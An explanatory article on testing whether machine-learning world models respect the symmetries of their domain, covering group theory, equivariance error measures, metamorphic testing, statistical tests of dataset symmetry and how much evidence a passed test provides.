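# Testing whether a model's world model respects the symmetries of its domain

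## What does it mean for a model to respect a symmetry of its domain?

A symmetry test transforms the input to a trained machine-learning model in a way that leaves the rules of the domain unchanged, then checks whether the model's output changes as those rules require. For example, rotating the board 90 degrees doesn't change the value of a Go position, and rotating a molecule in space doesn't change its energy. If a model gives the rotated Go position a different value, at least one of its two values is wrong, and the tester can tell this without knowing the correct value. Researchers also use these tests for a more ambitious purpose, to find out whether a model has learned how its domain works or has only picked up regularities that happen to fit its training data.

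### World models and surface correlations

*Flow Equivariant World Models* (Lillemark, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a world model as a system that can predict the future state of an environment from its starting conditions, and how an agent's actions would change that future. The debate over what neural networks learn needs a narrower definition, in which a network's world model is what it has learned about the states of its domain and how they change, counting only what affects its predictions.

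A surface correlation is a regularity in the training data that predicts well there but is not part of how the domain works. Suppose a network has to predict the winner of an unfinished game of noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), and in its training games the strongest player always took crosses and opened in the top-left corner, while weaker players opened elsewhere. A cross in the top-left corner then predicts a win, although the rules give that corner no advantage over the other three. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) formally splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the answer that the core part lacks, but it no longer does once the model is in use. Such a regularity is also commonly called a shortcut, which *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) defines as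 a spurious rule that holds within the training distribution and fails in real use.

High accuracy on familiar cases doesn't show whether a network has learned a world model or only surface correlations. In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (2026), Detkov and Thomson built artificial worlds of 1,024 states that followed rules. In one, for example, the action "right" always undid the action "left". They trained networks on 95 percent of the moves and held out the other 5 percent, each of which could be deduced from the training moves and the rule. Networks that saw every intermediate state during training fitted the training moves but scored no better than chance on the held-out ones. On average across several kinds of world, 64 percent of their errors came from treating two different actions as equivalent, even though the training moves contradicted this at almost every state.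 When Detkov and Thomson hid the intermediate states from the input, the same kind of network scored at least 93 percent on the held-out moves of the left-right world. The network could therefore represent the rule, but hadn't learned it when trained with the intermediate states visible.

In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) argue that even perfect accuracy doesn't settle whether a system has a world model. A programmer could predict every next board in noughts and crosses from a lookup table of move sequences, but they think it would be unhelpful to call this table a model of the game. They care about how a system arrives at its predictions and whether its success could carry over to new kinds of case. They also expect systems to mix world models with other methods. For example, a network trained on the board game Othello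 has an internal representation of the board but also uses brittle rules of thumb, so its world model only partly explains its behaviour. According to *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models* (2025), it is unclear whether large language models acquire world models or rely on surface regularities.

### Transformations, groups and orbits

A symmetry of a domain is a transformation of its states that leaves the rules unchanged. In noughts and crosses, eight transformations map the grid onto itself. Four are rotations, by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and four are reflections, across the two midlines and the two diagonals. A clockwise quarter turn, for example, moves a mark in the top-left corner to the top-right. All eight are symmetries of the game because they carry lines of three to lines of three, which leaves the rules unchanged. *Symmetry Alone Is Not an Ansatz* (Baumann, Linnhoff-Popien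 and Stein, 2026) uses the game as a test case for machine learning and counts 5,478 boards that legal play can reach. On every one of them, the result stays the same under all eight transformations. The game has these symmetries even though a single position can be lopsided, such as a board with one cross in a corner.

The eight transformations form a group, which means that combining any two of them, or undoing any one, gives a transformation that is also in the set. For example, a quarter turn followed by a reflection gives another of the eight, and an anticlockwise quarter turn undoes a clockwise one. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein, 2025) formally defines a group as a set with an associative operation that combines any two elements, an identity element that changes nothing, and an inverse for each element. The order of the transformations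 can matter. On this board, a quarter turn followed by a left-right flip gives a different result from the flip followed by the turn. The four turns alone also satisfy the definition, so they form a smaller group within the larger one.

A group action specifies what each element of a group does to a given kind of object. The identity must leave every object x unchanged, and acting with g₂ and then with g₁ must have the same effect as acting once with their combination g₁g₂, so that (g₁g₂)x = g₁(g₂x). The same group can act on several kinds of object, such as whole boards and single moves, and symmetry tests constantly rely on this.

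The orbit of an input is the set of all inputs that the group can reach from it. A board with a single cross in a corner has an orbit of four, the four corner openings. *Exploiting symmetry in variational quantum machine learning* (2022) notes that corners always go to corners, edges go to edges, and the centre stays where it is. The edge openings therefore form a second orbit and the centre opening a third, so the nine possible first moves fall into three orbits. The eight transformations yield only four corner openings because reflecting the board across the diagonal through the marked corner leaves it unchanged, so each opening turns up twice. A position with no symmetry of its own has an orbit of eight. The 5,478 boards fall into 765 orbits.

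### Invariance and equivariance

Let a model be a function f from inputs to outputs, and let gx be the input x after the transformation g. The model is invariant if f(gx) = f(x) for every g in the group and every input x. Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein illustrate this with an invariant face recogniser, which gives the same output for the Mona Lisa and its three rotated copies. In noughts and crosses, the answer to which side has won should be invariant.

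The best next move for crosses rotates with the board. If it is the top-left cell, then after a clockwise quarter turn it is the top-right cell, and a model that still recommended the top left would be wrong. The model f should therefore be equivariant, meaning that f(gx) = g′f(x), where g transforms the input x and g′ is the matching transformation of the output. Invariance is the special case in which g′ does nothing.

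If a transformation leaves an input unchanged, so that gx = x, the equation gives f(x) = g′f(x), and the output must have the same symmetry. All eight transformations leave the empty board unchanged. An equivariant model that outputs a single opening cell must therefore choose the centre, while one that outputs a probability for each cell can favour the corners, as long as all four have the same probability.

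### Predicting the next state

Many world models take in a state s and an action a and predict the state that follows. The state and the action then have to transform together. Park, Biza and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Symmetric Embeddings for Equivariant World Models*, give the condition, which in the notation used so far reads

f(gs, ga) = g f(s, a).

A model respects a symmetry if transforming the scene and the action and then predicting gives the same result as predicting first and then transforming the prediction. In one test world, with blocks on a grid, a quarter turn moves the blocks and also changes the action "up" to "left".

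A ball lies on a level table at (2, 1), which is 2 cm to the right of the centre and 1 cm forward of it. The action is a push that moves it 3 cm to the right, (3, 0), so a correct model predicts (5, 1). The symmetry g is an anticlockwise quarter turn about the centre, which takes (x, y) to (−y, x). The turned state is (−1, 2) and the turned push is (0, 3), so the model should predict (−1, 5). Turning the original prediction also gives (−1, 5), so the condition holds.

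Suppose a model saw only pushes to the right in training and learned to add the strength of the push to the first coordinate. It gets the original case right but predicts (2, 2) for the turned case, so it fails the test. A correct model will also predict (2, 2) if the tester turns the table but forgets to turn the push, and the tester will then mistake an error in the test for an error in the model.

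What g does to an action depends on the kind of action. If the tester slides the ball 10 cm to the right, its position becomes (12, 1), but the push is still (3, 0). In another world that Park and colleagues used, the actions drive the joints of a robot arm. Turning the whole scene leaves these actions unchanged, and mirroring it reverses their sign.

### The rules, the data and the model

The word "symmetric" can describe a domain's rules, the distribution of the training data or the trained model, and any of these can be symmetric when the others are not. A row of dominoes falls the same way whichever compass direction it points, so the rules are symmetric under rotation about the vertical axis. In *Learning Physical Dynamics with Subequivariant Graph Neural Networks*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2022) describe a test of GNS, a neural network that simulates the motion of particles. Its training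 data lacked this symmetry because it contained only dominoes falling from left to right. The trained model lacked it too, predicting further falls in that direction well but doing poorly when the scene was rotated horizontally.

A data distribution is symmetric when all members of an orbit are equally likely to occur. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues, 2025) contrasts baseballs, which appear in photographs in every orientation, with coffee mugs, which tend to appear with the handle at the side. Lawrence and colleagues measure the skew in a dataset by training a small network to tell original examples from randomly rotated copies. The network can do no better than 50 percent accuracy on symmetric data, and it approaches 100 percent when each object occurs in only one standard orientation. Several common datasets, including QM9 (small molecules) and ModelNet40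 (three-dimensional shapes), were far from uniform under rotation. The skew can help a model with its task. For example, a 6 looks much like a 9 after a half turn, so their usual orientation helps a model distinguish them. Lawrence and colleagues consider this a feature of the data rather than the rules, because 6 and 9 are distinct digits that only look similar.

Data can be symmetric even when the rules behind it are not. For example, recordings might show balls thrown equally often in every direction in space, but the law that governs their flight is not the same in every direction, because gravity pulls them down.

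A model can also have more symmetry than either its domain or its data. The architecture of some networks guarantees symmetry under all shifts, rotations and reflections of space, whatever weights they learn. Han and colleagues regard this constraint as too strong for scenes with gravity. Suppose such a network is given a single ball at rest in mid-air and no information about gravity. Every rotation about the ball leaves this input unchanged, so it must also leave the predicted displacement unchanged. Only a displacement of zero is unchanged by every rotation, so the network has to predict that the ball will hover. However, *Equivariant Sheaf Neural Networks* (2026) points out that even a strictly symmetric network can infer the direction of gravity from the velocity that objects accumulate in free fall.

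### Exact, approximate and conditional symmetries

Some symmetries concern only how a system is described, so they hold exactly. *Towards fully covariant machine learning* (Villar, Hogg and colleagues, 2023) calls these passive. For example, a protein folds the same way whatever coordinate axes a researcher uses to record the positions of its atoms, and no experiment is needed to show this. An active symmetry concerns a physical change, such as rotating the protein itself. Whether the rotated protein folds the same way is an empirical question, since the Earth's gravity could have made a difference. Active symmetries often hold only approximately.

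*Approximately Equivariant Networks for Imperfectly Symmetric Dynamics* (2022) gives the example of heat spreading through a metal plate. The heat equation is fully symmetric under rotation, but a real plate varies slightly in thickness or composition, so heat spreads through it only roughly symmetrically. In the paper's definition, a function f is ε-approximately equivariant if the distance between f(gx) and g′f(x) never exceeds ε for any g in the group. Exact equivariance is the case ε = 0.

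Other symmetries hold only under a condition. Near the ground, gravity pulls in one direction, so the only rotations and reflections about a point that remain symmetries are those that preserve that direction: turns about the vertical and reflections in vertical planes. Tilting a path can produce motion that gravity doesn't allow. A ball thrown horizontally travels forward and curves downward. If that whole path is tilted until the throw points straight up, the ball rises while curving to one side, but a real ball thrown straight up comes straight back down. Horizontal shifts remain symmetries, and so do vertical shifts if the field is uniform and the space has no boundary, as in the simulations of *Equivariant Sheaf Neural Networks*. Adding a floor breaks the vertical symmetry because a ball released from higher up takes longer to land.

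Tilts become symmetries again if the gravity vector is one of the inputs and rotates with everything else, so a claim that a domain is symmetric under rotation has to specify what rotates and what stays fixed. Villar and colleagues used gravity as an input when modeling a double pendulum with springs. In one rotation-equivariant network, they replaced the true gravity vector with an unknown vector that the network learned along with its weights. The learned vector ended up 0.00016 radians, about a hundredth of a degree, from the true direction of gravity.

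Some symmetries hold only where no obstacles are in the way. On an open floor, a step forward and a step right lead to the same spot in either order, and a step left undoes a step right. Detkov and Thomson used simulated rooms where these regularities held only about 80 percent of the time, because the agent sometimes collided with objects. They tested their models at places away from the collisions.

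A model can satisfy the equation for a symmetry that its domain really has and still get many inputs wrong. *Improving fine-grained expressivity of graph neural networks* (2026) observes that symmetry specifies only which inputs a model must treat as equivalent, not whether it can tell other inputs apart. Baumann and colleagues built all eight board symmetries into a simulated quantum circuit that had to classify boards as a win for crosses, a win for noughts or neither. It classified about 68 percent of the test boards correctly, where guessing would get a third. Adding components that act directly on the winning lines, with the symmetry unchanged, raised this to about 76 percent. The lookup table that Li and colleagues imagine would also respect all eight symmetries if every entry were correct, but they would still not call it a model of the game.

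## How is a symmetry test run and scored?

The tester starts by naming a transformation and the inputs for which it is a symmetry. A quarter turn of the board is not a symmetry of chess in general, because pawns move in only one direction and castling depends on where the king and rook started. So when Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested a chess engine in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, they rotated only positions without pawns or castling.

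The tester then draws inputs from this set and transforms them. With a finite group, such as the eight symmetries of a noughts and crosses board, the tester can try every transformation. Rotations in space form a continuous group, so the tester has to choose a sample. According to *Generator-Aligned Representation Interfaces for Diagnostic Soft Equivariance* (2026), good results on a finite sample are evidence only about the sampled transformations.

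Combinations of transformations need their own tests, because models that learn a symmetry from data usually respect it only approximately. A model that is exactly equivariant under g₁ and g₂ for every input is also equivariant under their combination, since f(g₁g₂x) = g₁′f(g₂x) = g₁′g₂′f(x). For such a model, testing a quarter turn and one reflection would be enough, because together they generate all eight board symmetries. But if the error is at most ε₁ for one transformation and ε₂ for the other, the error for the combination can reach ε₁ + ε₂, assuming that g₁′ preserves distances. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) warns of this compounding.

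The tester also has to state how the output should transform (g′). When a molecule rotates, the forces on its atoms rotate with it and its energy stays the same. The tester should fix this rule before looking at the results, because fitting g′ to the model's outputs could hide real errors. The domain supplies the rule for outputs, but the rule for a network's internal activations is often unknown, and *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2026) proposes a measure that doesn't need it.

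The last steps are to compare the outputs and summarise the differences in a number. In *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance*, Shen, Nowara and colleagues (2025) rotate a molecule at random, run the model on it and rotate the output back. This puts all the predictions for one molecule in its original orientation, where they should agree.

### Distances between predictions

When the output is a set of numbers, the most direct measure is the squared distance

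‖f(gx) − g′f(x)‖²,

averaged over inputs and transformations. Take again the ball at (2, 1), pushed 3 cm to the right, and the model that adds the strength of any push to the first coordinate. After the quarter turn it predicted (2, 2) instead of (−1, 5), so the squared distance is 3² + 3² = 18. The half turn gives 36, the three-quarter turn gives 18 and no turn gives 0, for an average of 18 square centimetres.

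Shen and colleagues instead measure how much the turned-back predictions scatter around their own average. In symbols, they compute the average over the group of

‖g′⁻¹f(gx) − μ(x)‖²,

where g′⁻¹ undoes g′ and μ(x) is the average of g′⁻¹f(gx) over the group. They also divide by the number of output coordinates, which makes no difference to percentages. For the ball, the four turned-back predictions are (5, 1), (2, −2), (−1, 1) and (2, 4). Their average is (2, 1), and each lies 3 cm from it, so the equivariance error is 9.

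This version has the advantage of showing how much of the model's ordinary prediction error comes from its failure to respect the symmetry. If the model's loss is the mean squared error over randomly transformed data, the loss equals the squared error of the averaged prediction plus the equivariance error. The correct answer for the ball is (5, 1), so the four turned-back predictions have squared errors of 0, 18, 36 and 18, which average 18. The averaged prediction, (2, 1), has a squared error of 9, and the equivariance error is the other 9. Half of this model's loss therefore comes from failing to respect the symmetry.

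The measure does not detect the other half. The averaged prediction (2, 1) is where the ball started, and a model that always predicted that the ball would stay put would be perfectly equivariant but wrong about every push. *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries* (2026) proves that adding any equivariant function to a model leaves its equivariance error unchanged, so the measure cannot detect a mistake that turns with the input.

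Equivariance error is easier to interpret as a percentage of the loss than in square centimetres, but the percentage can rise even when the model's symmetry is not getting worse. In one of Shen and colleagues' training runs, it rose from 0.1 to 0.3 percent because the equivariance error had levelled off while the rest of the loss kept falling. Averages also hide whether the errors favour a particular orientation. Eissler, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *How simple can you go?*, treat this as a separate question about their molecular model.

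With a continuous group, the tester must estimate the scatter from N sampled rotations. The sampled predictions lie closer to their own average than to the true one, so the raw estimate is too low, and multiplying it by N/(N − 1) corrects this. Shen and colleagues found that five to ten rotations per molecule gave stable estimates. The error is rarely exactly zero, even for a network with built-in symmetry, because computers round numbers.

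### Raw scores and probabilities

A classifier typically computes a raw score for each class, then converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides the results by their sum. A tester can compare outputs before or after this conversion. Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023), in *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, do both. For raw scores they use half the squared distance, ½‖f(x) − f(gx)‖². For probabilities they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

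Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability of class i for the original input and qᵢ is its probability for the transformed input. The divergence is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical.

Suppose a network classifies a noughts and crosses board as a win for crosses, a win for noughts or neither. Its raw scores are (2, 1, 0) for one board and (5, 4, 3) for the same board rotated. The probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 in both cases, because adding 3 to every score multiplies every exponential by e³, which cancels in the division. The KL divergence is therefore zero, while the raw-score measure is ½(9 + 9 + 9) = 13.5.

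This network's answers respect the symmetry, but the function that computes its raw scores doesn't, so whether it passes depends on what the tester wants to know. The raw-score distance can penalise differences that don't affect any answer, and the divergence can miss differences that exist just before the final step.

The KL divergence also depends on which output comes first. Between the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), it is 0.37 in one direction and 0.51 in the other. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* uses the KL divergence for classifiers and checks the results against two symmetric alternatives and a raw-score measure. All the measures led to the same qualitative conclusions, although they agreed less for shifts, the hardest of the transformations outside the training distribution.

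In other cases, the choice of measure reverses the result. Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, rotated images in steps of 45 degrees and compared trained image classifiers with untrained ones that had random weights. One measure was the divergence between output probabilities, and by that measure the untrained networks were more invariant than even the networks with built-in rotation symmetry. Kvinge and colleagues suspect that an untrained network's output hardly depends on its input, so it gives a rotated image nearly the same probabilities as any other image. The untrained networks did much worse on a measure that divided the change in internal features by the typical distance between the features of different images.

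Dividing by the typical difference between inputs helps protect against this kind of false pass. So does a sensitivity control, which is a change to the input that should change the output. For example, if crosses have won, swapping all the noughts and crosses on the board should change the classifier's answer.

### Vanishingly small transformations

A tester who rotates images has to decide how far to rotate them. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, avoid this choice by measuring the response to a vanishingly small transformation. Let g_t be a rotation by the angle t. Rotating the input by t, running the model and turning the output back gives

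h(t) = g_t′⁻¹ f(g_t x).

If the model is equivariant, h(t) is the same for every t. The Lie derivative is the rate at which h(t) changes at t = 0. Gruver and colleagues reduce it to a single number, the local equivariance error, by squaring its magnitude, dividing by the number of outputs and averaging over a dataset.

The computation uses automatic differentiation, which also computes the gradients for training neural networks. The tester writes a short function that takes an angle, rotates the image by that angle, applies the model and, if the output is an image, rotates it back. The software then differentiates this function with respect to the angle, at an angle of zero. The rotation has to interpolate between pixels so that the image changes smoothly with the angle. The chain rule also lets the tester trace the error to individual layers. Gruver and colleagues used the method to compare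 410 image classifiers.

If the Lie derivatives are zero for every input, the model is equivariant under every transformation that can be built up from small steps. For example, a 90-degree rotation is a series of tiny rotations, so if none of them changes h, the full rotation doesn't either. This holds only if the derivative is zero at every rotated image along the way, which can't be verified by averaging over a dataset.

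The local equivariance error can be zero even when a large rotation changes a model's output. Suppose a classifier assigns probability 1 to "cat" for an upright photograph of a cat, and rotating the photograph by t changes this to (1 + cos t)/2. The rate of change is −½ sin t, which is zero at t = 0. The local equivariance error on a dataset of upright photographs is therefore zero, yet a half turn takes the probability from 1 to 0. The probability falls fastest around a quarter turn, but the dataset contains no photographs at that angle. A small slope can also produce a large change over a wide angle. If the probability changes by 0.002 per degree in the same direction, it changes by 0.36 over a half turn. No series of small rotations in the plane turns an image into its mirror image, so the Lie derivative for rotations does not measure how the model responds to reflections.

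Gruver and colleagues therefore call the Lie derivative a proxy for global equivariance in practice. They add that global equivariance isn't always desirable, since it covers transformations as drastic as shifting an image by 75 percent.

### Consistency rules and metamorphic testing

A symmetry test is one case of a more general kind of check, which Fluri and colleagues describe with two relations, P and Q. If the inputs stand in relation P, then the true answers stand in relation Q:

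P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(y₁, y₂, …).

For the value of a Go position, P could be "the second board is a rotated copy of the first" and Q "the two values are equal". If the inputs satisfy P and the model's answers violate Q, at least one answer is wrong. The tester can conclude this without knowing the true answers, but the test doesn't show which one is wrong. The size of the violation puts a lower limit on the error. If two values that should be equal differ by 0.6, at least one is off by 0.3 or more.

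The test can also use rules that aren't symmetries. A forecaster who gives Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning the football World Cup must give it at least a 50 percent chance of getting through the group stage. Forecasts of the men's 100-metre world record time must not rise from one year to the next.

The idea comes from software testing, where it is often impractical to check whether a program's output is correct. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed building new test cases from old ones whose outputs had looked right. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network it is hard to verify that a route is the shortest, but swapping the start and the end must give the same distance. A bug in their program replaced the best distance found so far with the latest one, even if the latest was longer.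 The program reported a distance of 34 from c to a. They show that running it from a to c, and on the two parts of the route separately, can expose the bug.

Swapping the ends can expose a bug because the program then goes through different intermediate steps, where the same bug will probably produce a different distance. If the bug distorts both distances equally, the program still passes. The rule doesn't hold for networks with one-way links. Chen and colleagues also give the example of a program for solving simultaneous equations, which must return the same solution when two of the equations are swapped.

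Fluri and colleagues regard their checks as metamorphic testing for cases where humans don't know the right answer, not just cases where it is hard to obtain. They caution that finding no violations doesn't mean there are none.

### Choices that decide the result

How the tester searches for violations can matter more than which measure they use. Fluri and colleagues tested a model that predicts whether a legal case involves a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. Rewording one fact of the case should not change the prediction. When they reworded a randomly chosen fact, the prediction flipped only if it had been close to 50 percent. But half of the model's "no violation" predictions flipped when they reworded the fact it weighted most heavily. In chess, a search that evolved positions towards greater inconsistency found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling.

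Testing randomly sampled inputs estimates how often the model fails on inputs of that kind. Adversarial search is better at finding rare and severe failures, but its failure rate does not estimate how often users will encounter a failure.

A tester faces a similar choice between reporting the mean error and the worst case. Suppose rotating the board changes a model's evaluation by 1.0 for one position in 10,000 and not at all for the rest. The mean change is 0.0001 and the largest is 1.0. The definition of ε-approximate equivariance uses the largest change. However, a tester sees only the largest error in the sample, which can't shrink and often grows as the sample gets bigger. Comparing two models on their worst cases is therefore fair only if both had the same number of trials. In their forecasting tests, Fluri and colleagues report the mean violation and the share of violations above 0.2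 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Some models give different answers to the same input. Language models from OpenAI did so even at a temperature of zero, which is supposed to minimise randomness. To find out how much of the measured inconsistency is noise, the tester can repeat identical inputs and score the answers as if the inputs had been transformed. Fluri and colleagues did this for a test that paraphrased forecasting questions. They asked the identical question four times and found that randomness accounted for less than 20 percent of the violations above 0.2.

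The transformation can also introduce artefacts. Rotating an image by 45 degrees moves its pixels off the grid, so the software has to interpolate between them, which blurs fine detail. It also has to fill in the corners of the frame. A model's output may then change because of the blur rather than the new orientation. One possible control is to rotate the image by 45 degrees and back again, which leaves it blurred but upright. Another solution is to use only quarter turns, which keep every pixel of a square image on the grid. Shen and colleagues did this for molecules stored as three-dimensional grids.

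Shifting an image by whole pixels fits the grid exactly, but Gruver and colleagues point out that it misses errors from aliasing. Aliasing occurs when a grid is too coarse for some fine detail and records it as a false, coarser pattern. Many networks create such patterns internally when they reduce an image's resolution, and detecting the resulting errors requires shifts by a fraction of a pixel.

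### Testing a dataset for a symmetry

If the tester doesn't know whether the domain has the symmetry, they can use data to test whether the inputs are symmetrically distributed or whether the right answers transform as the symmetry requires. *Non-parametric Hypothesis Tests for Distributional Group Symmetry* (2023) develops tests for both.

A randomisation test can check whether the inputs are symmetric. *Randomization Tests for Conditional Group Symmetry* (2024) analyses this method. Suppose a dataset records the compass directions of 200 throws. The tester draws each direction as an arrow of length one and averages the arrows. A long average arrow suggests that the throws favour some direction. The tester then turns each arrow by its own random angle and recalculates the average, doing this 99 times in total. If the original average arrow is longer than all 99 others, the p-value is 1 in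 100, meaning that data without a favoured direction would give such an extreme result only 1 percent of the time. The classifier that Lawrence and colleagues train to recognise rotated examples serves the same purpose, but the tester doesn't have to think of a suitable statistic. *A bootstrap approach for testing invariance under parameterized group actions* (2026) deals with symmetries whose axis has to be estimated from the data.

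A skewed set of inputs is not evidence against a symmetry of the rules, as in the example of the dominoes that fell only from left to right. The relation between inputs and right answers is more informative about the rules. *Testing for geometric invariance and equivariance* (Christie and Aston, 2022) tests this relation. For example, a tester might have temperatures measured at many points on a metal plate and want to check whether a quarter turn about the centre leaves the temperature pattern unchanged. The tester picks a measured point at random, rotates its position and finds the measured point closest to the new position. If the pattern is symmetric, the two temperatures should be similar.

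How similar they should be depends on how quickly temperature can vary across the plate and how noisy the measurements are, and the tester has to supply assumptions about both. For a point i whose rotated position is closest to point j, the test calculates

D = |g′Yᵢ − Yⱼ| − V(gXᵢ, Xⱼ),

where X is a position, Y is a measured temperature and V is the largest difference in true temperature that the assumptions allow between the two positions. Here g′ does nothing, because rotating a point doesn't change its temperature. If the symmetry holds, noise pushes D up to a chosen threshold t with a probability of at most p_t. The tester makes m such comparisons and counts how many reach the threshold. The p-value is the probability of getting at least that many successes in m independent trials that each succeed with probability p_t. For example, if p_t is 0.05 and 12 out of 100 comparisons reach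 the threshold, the p-value is about 0.004, which is strong evidence against the symmetry.

Christie and Aston tried the test on images of handwritten digits. They labelled a mirrored 3 as not a 3, and did the same for the other digits that look wrong in a mirror. They assumed the labels contained no noise, so a single excessive difference was enough to reject the symmetry. They found nine such differences in 1,000 comparisons for the digit 3, and the test correctly rejected mirror symmetry for all seven digits they had labelled this way. Since they assigned the labels themselves, the experiment shows that the test can detect a known asymmetry.

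A low p-value counts against the symmetry, but a high one doesn't prove it, because the data may be too sparse or noisy to reveal an asymmetry. If a rotated point lands far from every measured point, V is large and the test accepts almost any difference. Christie and Aston simulated data from a function that was not symmetric under quarter turns. With little noise, the test rejected the symmetry in 8 percent of simulations when they used 100 data points and 100 comparisons, and in all of them when they used 1,000 of each. When the standard deviation of the noise was about as large as the function's whole range, the test rejected the symmetry in 9 percent of simulations, even with 1,000 of each.

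Assuming that the symmetry is absent and trying to reject that assumption doesn't work either, because every symmetric function has asymmetric ones arbitrarily close to it. The temperature pattern on the plate could be asymmetric by a millionth of a degree, and no finite set of noisy measurements could rule this out. Christie and Aston suggest instead testing the hypothesis that the asymmetry is at least some threshold δ. Rejecting it would show that the symmetry holds to within δ, but they leave constructing such a test to future work.

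## How much does a passed test show?

A model that is right about its domain must pass. Let f* be the function that gives the right answers. If g is a symmetry of the domain and g′ is the corresponding change to the answer, then f*(gx) = g′f*(x) for every input x, so a model that answers correctly for both x and gx also satisfies the equation. But a model can satisfy the equation and still give wrong answers. Metamorphic testing has the same limit. *Bug or not Bug?* (2023) points out that a program that violates none of its metamorphic relations may still be incorrect.

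A model that is right about the domain will pass the test, but a wrong model can pass too. How much a pass shows depends on how many wrong models would pass and how likely training is to produce one of them.

### Counting the wrong rules that pass

A two-by-two grid of black or white cells has 2⁴ = 16 patterns, which fall into six orbits under quarter turns. The table lists these orbits with the answers to two yes-or-no questions about the patterns.

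| Orbit | Patterns | Do two black cells share an edge? | Are at least two cells black? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All white | 1 | No | No |
| One black cell | 4 | No | No |
| Two black cells sharing an edge | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Two black cells on a diagonal | 2 | No | Yes |
| Three black cells | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| All black | 1 | Yes | Yes |

A yes-or-no rule assigns an answer to each of the 16 patterns, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible rules. An invariant rule has to give the same answer throughout an orbit, which leaves six free choices, one for each orbit, and 2⁶ = 64 rules. A rule picked at random therefore has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing the symmetry test. But if the right rule is invariant, 63 wrong rules also pass, including one that gives the opposite of the right answer for all 16 patterns.

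Suppose the right rule is the one in the third column, which checks whether two black cells share an edge. The rule in the last column, which only counts black cells, agrees with it on 14 of the 16 patterns. If the training data contained no diagonal pairs, the count would be a surface correlation that predicts every training answer. It would also pass the symmetry test, because turning the grid doesn't change the number of black cells. So a symmetry test can expose a surface correlation only if the correlation breaks the symmetry.

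A pass shows that the model's answers are consistent within each orbit, but it doesn't show which answers are correct. To identify the right rule, the tester would still need the correct answer for one pattern from each orbit, which means six labelled cases instead of 16. In noughts and crosses, the 5,478 boards fall into 765 orbits, so a pass leaves 765 answers to check, or 14 percent of the total. Eight transformations can reduce the number of answers to check by at most a factor of eight, because no orbit has more than eight members.

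### How far a pass should change the tester's mind

Training doesn't pick rules at random, so the figure of one in 1,024 doesn't measure how much evidence a real pass provides. That depends on whether the flawed models that training might plausibly produce would have failed the test. The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo makes this a general requirement in *Severe Testing* (2025), arguing that a pass is evidence for a claim only to the extent that the test would probably have exposed any flaws in the claim.

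Bayes' rule puts numbers on the idea. Let p be the tester's prior probability that the model has the intended world model. Let a be the probability that such a model passes, and b the probability that a model relying on surface correlations passes. After a pass, the probability that the model has the intended world model is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

With illustrative values of p = 0.2, a = 0.95 and b = 0.05, this is 0.19/(0.19 + 0.04), so the tester's belief rises from 0.2 to about 0.83. If the developers used data augmentation, and this raises the rival's pass rate b to 0.9, the same behaviour in the test raises the tester's belief only to 0.19/(0.19 + 0.72), or about 0.21, so the tester learns almost nothing from it.

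The calculation treats surface correlations as a single rival, but Mayo warns against comparing a claim with only one alternative when others exist. In one of her examples, a white swan fits the claim that 90 percent of swans are white far better than the claim that all swans are black. But it hardly tests the 90 percent claim, because it doesn't rule out other percentages. In the grid example, a rule that looks only at the top-left cell would fail the symmetry test, but the rule that counts black cells would pass. Suppose the tester splits the rival's prior of 0.8 equally between a kind that passes 5 percent of the time and a symmetric kind that always passes. A pass then raises belief in the intended world model only to 0.19/(0.19 + 0.02 + 0.4), or about 0.31. Belief in the symmetric rival rises from 0.4 to 0.66, which makes it the leading explanation. Such rivals are common in physics,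 where many laws of force have the same rotational symmetry.

Mayo measures how thoroughly a test has probed a claim, not how probable the claim is. She thinks Bayesian tests need a separate check for thoroughness, partly because they can ignore how the tester searched for the result. If a flawed model has a 5 percent chance of passing each of 20 independent symmetry tests, it has a 64 percent chance of passing at least one. A tester who reports only the passes can therefore make the model look good, even though each test on its own would probably have exposed it.

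### Passes that reveal little

The simplest way to pass is to ignore the input. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a judge that always gives the same verdict to a thermometer welded to a fixed reading, which is invariant to everything. A constant answer is less likely to pass when the output should turn with the input. In noughts and crosses, a model that always recommends the top-left cell fails when the tester turns the board, but one that always recommends the centre passes, because every turn and reflection leaves the centre where it is.

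A model with built-in symmetry passes a symmetry test regardless of what it has learned. Wang (2026) proves this in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* for world models that encode a scene as a list of numbers and predict how the list will change. The result holds for any weights, including the random ones a network starts with, so Wang treats a passed test mainly as a check that the code works as intended.

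The input encoding can have the same effect. Before evaluating a noughts and crosses board, a program could turn or reflect it into whichever of its eight versions comes first in a fixed list. All eight versions would then reach the network as the same input and receive the same value. A molecular model that takes in only the distances between atoms gives the same output however the molecule is rotated. In both cases, the network may have learned nothing about the symmetry.

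Developers can also make any model equivariant by averaging its predictions over transformed copies of the input:

F(x) = the average over all g in the group of g′⁻¹f(gx).

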